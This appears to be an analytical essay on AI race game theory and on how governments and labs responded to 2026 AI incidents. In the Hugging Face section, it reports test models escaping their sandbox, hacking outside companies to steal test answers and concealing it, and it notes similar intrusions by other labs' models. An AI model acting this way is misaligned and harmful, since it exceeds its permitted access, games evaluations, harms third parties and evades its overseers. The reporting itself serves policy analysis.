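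*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. They agree that the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI, and securitization would move more of the competition into those uses.

### Why a greater danger might not deter anyone

So far, somebody has misread the disaster or exploited it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rational states that understood the danger perfectly would race anyway. Tan, a finance scholar, models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). It is worth V and works safely with probability π. The state that deploys it first pays a cost I, and the other gets a share S of the value. If the system fails, each side loses D. The expected payoffs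 are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of leading, (1 − 2S)πV − I. The loss D cancels because it appears in both payoffs. The catastrophe reaches everyone, so a state that holds back while its rival deploys gets no protection from a failure.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the first side to deploy wins 100 and the other gets nothing, deployment costs nothing, and there is a 0.1 chance of a failure that does D in damage to each side. Going first is then worth 90 − 0.1D and following is worth −0.1D. If D is 200, those payoffs are 70 and −20. If D is 2,000, they are −110 and −200. Going first is better than following by 90 in both cases, so each side still prefers it when D is 2,000, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of values where this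 happens the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike survives if its enemy also refrains, but a state that strikes and fails to destroy the enemy's arsenal suffers retaliation. Because the loss comes from striking rather than waiting, more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

The result gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose one side puts its own chance of failure at 0.05 and its rival's at 0.2. Leading is then worth 95 − 0.05D to that side and following is worth −0.2D. The gap is 95 + 0.15D, which is 125 when D is 200 and 395 when D is 2,000, so a disaster that convinced this side of the danger would make it hurry. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds the attitude in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam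 Altman, though at most one of them can be running the safest company. Anthropic's research body, the Anthropic Institute, made a version of the argument in a text quoted in the LessWrong post *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race by itself. But this conclusion rests on treating the event mainly as evidence of how bad a failure would be. People might also conclude that failure is more likely than they thought, and that probability does not cancel out of the gap. If both sides in the illustration raised their estimate from 0.1 to 0.5, the gap would fall from 90 to 50. Each side would still have a reason to go first, but if deployment has a cost, a large enough fall in the gap could remove that reason. A disaster might equally convince leaders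 that the technology is more powerful than they had realised and so strengthen the reason to race, which is roughly the Sputnik effect. Doubling the prize to 200, for example, would double the original gap to 180.

### When restraint becomes stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, an American policy research institute, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, the expected damage from a riskier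 system.

If a country accelerates while its rival holds back, it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is larger, neither country has a reason to accelerate while the other holds back. D does not cancel here, because the first country to accelerate creates a danger that would otherwise be absent.

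In the illustration, mutual restraint is safe and gives each side an even chance of the prize, worth 50. If both race, each has an even chance of leading, and both face the same 0.1 risk of failure.

| What one side does | What its rival does | Payoff if D = 200 | Payoff if D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Holds back | 70 | −110 |
| Holds back | Races | −20 | −200 |
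| Races | Races | 25 | −155 |

At the lower D, a state is 20 better off breaking the restraint than keeping it, and at the higher D it is 160 worse off. The two choices are equal when D is 400. But if its rival is already racing, the state is 45 better off racing too, whatever the value of D, because D cancels out as it does in Tan's model. The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe states deciding whether to start a race, while real states are already in one and expect their rivals to keep going.

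A disaster could therefore make a pause stable without making it happen. It could still help, because a side that fears a larger loss can hold back with less trust in its rival. In the illustration, when D is 500, a side does better by holding back only if it is more than about 82 per cent sure that its rival will too. When D is 2,000, it needs to be only about 22 per cent sure. These figures assume equal confidence in both sides' safety, and the saviour premium would raise the trust needed.

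Others have reached similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which a state does better to cooperate if it can rely on the other to do the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible in race models that include accumulating existential risks. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely doom must be before a mutual pause becomes stable. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a side that breaks a mutual pause does not risk losing to a rival that has stopped.

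Verification remains the hard part. Neither government will rely on a promise it cannot check, and a disaster does not create inspectors or ways to monitor computer chips. Tan adds that good monitoring could backfire near the end of a race, because a state that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Does the winner take everything?

Tan's result depends heavily on the follower getting almost nothing. If the leader in the illustration won 60 and the follower 40, the advantage of going first would shrink from 90 to 18, and with equal shares it would vanish. Tan therefore favors a treaty to share the gains, and a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. In Tan's view, a warning shot would matter if it led governments to adopt such measures. Tan concedes that nobody could pay the ideal deposit, which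 would be twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

AI has not been winner-takes-all so far. Google and Anthropic had models comparable to GPT-4 within about a year of its release, and Abraham and colleagues note that a country may gain by copying the leader or by putting AI to use more widely. Tan's assumption, however, concerns a future system that improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but leaders who expect it have the same incentive to race whether or not they are right. Katzke and Futerman accept a similar assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that such a prize would also raise the risk of war between the great powers and of losing control of the system. They conclude that a state that puts its own survival first should prefer an agreement to racing.

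### Leaders who fear for their own lives

A government might reach that conclusion without a disaster. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works full-time on the campaign group Evitable, argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* that people are wrong to compare AI with nuclear power or terrorism. Politicians could wait for a reactor accident or a terrorist attack before acting because their own lives were seldom at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, without a smaller one happening first. Krueger expects that politicians who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. His best precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, Washington and Moscow both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about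 the details.

The precedent supports Krueger's view that leaders can act on a warning, but these leaders responded by building the bomb. Scientists warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might get one, and the Manhattan Project followed. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the details that Krueger mentions. The Americans wanted a working system of inspection before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

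An uncontrolled AI might threaten its owner, unlike a bomb in storage. The closest nuclear counterpart, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions, is the Manhattan Project physicists' fear that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that the chance was small, and went ahead with the test. Nobody can yet do such a calculation for advanced AI, so a president who feared for his life would have to choose which experts to believe.

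## What did the AI incidents of 2026 set off?

The American government began restraining frontier AI in the spring of 2026 in response to a model's demonstrated abilities, three months before the incident that alarmed the industry. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling President Biden's safety measures, but within weeks of the announcement it was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported, and the Commerce Department had arranged to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

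On 21 May the White House abruptly cancelled a ceremony to sign an executive order on the subject, after David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, intervened. Trump signed the order in early June. According to *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), it told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Companies could choose to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release.

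Later that month the government went well beyond its own order by making Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asking OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Sacks objected that Trump had promised to win a global race by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Two evaluations had just found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones at cybersecurity, so limiting only American companies might protect nobody. The limits applied only to access to finished models, so the companies could keep training new ones.

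The companies were already asking for rules. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

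### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online. They guessed that the answers to their test were at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and testing materials, and broke into its systems to take them. Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had done it (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). The models had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs.

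The damage was small and nobody was hurt. People were alarmed because nobody had told the models to attack anyone. The models had organised themselves to cheat and had concealed what they were doing. The next day, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) used "warning shot" in its broad sense. Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI called it unprecedented, whereas Microsoft had treated Sydney as a product fault.

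Other companies then disclosed similar cases. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by 9 September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation during tests, and Meta had reported one of its own. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The idea that better AI is the remedy also appeared within days. Hugging Face had first tried to defend itself with an American model, but the model's safeguards got in the way, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave the company a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions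 on hacking.

### Who asked for a slowdown, and who refused

On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total later reached 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

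The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, under rules that also bound their rivals, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, "They don't want a pause." The 2023 open letter had asked for an immediate pause, but most of the people running the laboratories had not signed it.

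The White House kept to voluntary measures. On 3 and 4 August, it reviewed a testing framework under the June order with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). A month later, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The argument intensified in early September, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI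 could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. The day Coxon announced his resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face models had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would coordinate limits on progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian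 ones. Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

Within 24 hours the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Trump did not agree, telling reporters that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the warnings fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported. Vice President Vance said AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Nobody,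 however, had named a model that would be released later as a result.

The administration's formal response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. They should also keep their models from hacking systems in unintended ways. The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Sacks presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only a start.

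### How much did the companies slow down?

Altman said the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The company's written statements were narrower. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, which it had never meant to release, and would tighten its controls even if that slowed research. Axios later described the interruption as a pause in parts of frontier development. However long the interruption lasted, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after disclosing the incident.

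Anthropic announced a clearer delay on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. In its main slowdown of the year, the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect the finished model from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had caused the delay. In September, however, he had given the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for pacing.

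Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this wait absurdly short. He supposed that if six more generations of Claude followed once AI began improving itself, the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then to negotiate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, continued to reject a pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

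The delay looks even smaller given how fast Anthropic was working. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff inside the company from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. At double speed, a company that lost six weeks of a year would still make as much progress as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old rate. Anthropic's delay set it back less than this, because work on its existing models could continue.

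METR's estimate cannot show that Anthropic ignored its chief executive's advice, because only the last seven weeks of the period came after his first essay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the slowdown in September. But by 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Not all four advanced the frontier. The fourth was notable mainly for matching rivals at coding for about half the cost.

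Some companies had promised to act if a model became dangerous enough. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" level of risk at which it pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the July models had reached that level, but at the end of the month OpenAI had not said whether it agreed. By December OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra critical for hacking, the UK AI Security Institute noted, and the model was still on sale. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. The company judged that its July models had not crossed it, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Gwern's complaint about warning shots still applies to these commitments, because the companies themselves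 decide whether an event counts.

Outside evaluators can at least disagree in public. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These arrangements are probably the most concrete change since July. But the companies can still withhold evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

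### Pause, rules, security or race?

No government ordered a pause in frontier AI development. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic were partial and temporary, and Amodei's proposals would slow development without stopping it.

The accord's clause on hacking resembles narrow regulation but is voluntary. The binding rules came from the states and mostly predate July. California's law, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but its governor signed the law in July, too soon for the bill to have been written in response to the Hugging Face incident. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken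 or defeat audit requirements in states including Massachusetts while its leaders were calling for restraint.

Congress had not passed a frontier safety law by early December. Representative Josh Gottheimer had cited the break-ins as grounds for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a statement from his office. The November elections improved the prospects for such a law. Democrats won control of the Senate, according to ABC News projections in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), and calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei's second essay proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limiting the speed of self-improvement. The main dispute is over whether a federal law should override state rules. Amodei wants it to set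 a minimum that states can exceed.

The classified tests and access limits of June were already signs of securitization. In November the United States also began requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That rule slows China's development without restricting America's. By early December Congress was considering even stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

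The race went on, but there is little sign that the July incident accelerated it. The speed-up that METR measured had already begun in late 2025. Competition with China affected the response mainly as a reason for refusing to slow down.

Governments did begin to cooperate on warnings. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would resemble the notification convention that followed Chernobyl more than a limit on development. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI and disclosing risks, to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

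China's public position also shifted. Two months after the Foreign Ministry dismissed the American warnings, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit anyone to a slowdown, but it makes Bessent's certainty that China would never pause a little harder to justify.

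### What changed people's minds?

Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the shift in opinion to the Hugging Face attack, reports of misuse, and the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience of AI. The dates suggest that different causes mattered to different people. Fear of misuse best explains Washington's actions in the spring, because hackers could have used Mythos in attacks. It explains less about the July statement, because the misuse report Martin cites, in which Anthropic described attempts to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, came out in September.

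Fear of self-improving AI probably mattered most to the companies' researchers. Anthropic had raised it in June, the July statement was about automated AI development, and Amodei listed it first in September. The break-in made the danger easier to picture by showing capable models pursuing a goal in ways their developers had not intended. Without the break-in, the researchers might well have published something similar, but later and to a smaller audience.

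Some people suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the statement. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* mentions this theory but credits the statement to two advocacy groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Altman did say that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A leading company also has reason to prefer rules that bind everyone, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would let developers keep their commercial advantage. But AI shares fell after Amodei's first essay, and Altman postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing, citing safety. Commercial interest better explains the companies' requests for collective limits than their decision to start warning investors and customers about their own products.

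### Why these incidents are weak evidence about a catastrophe

The people who reacted most strongly to the break-in already understood AI well enough to imagine a worse one. Most other people lost nothing, and even Amodei acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss. A disaster with thousands of deaths would involve bereaved families, courts and politicians who had never heard of Hugging Face. They could respond far more harshly than anyone did in 2026, or aim at the wrong target.

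The July case was also unusually easy to investigate and forgive. OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker within days, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked it for collaborating. After a catastrophe, a company facing ruinous lawsuits would have reason to say much less. The attacker and the known victims were also all American, so nobody could treat the incident as foreign aggression.

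Trump and Bessent refused to slow down when refusing seemed to have few downsides, and mass deaths could change that. But their reason was that China would continue, and an American catastrophe would not remove that reason unless Chinese leaders were also frightened or agreed to limits that both governments could check.
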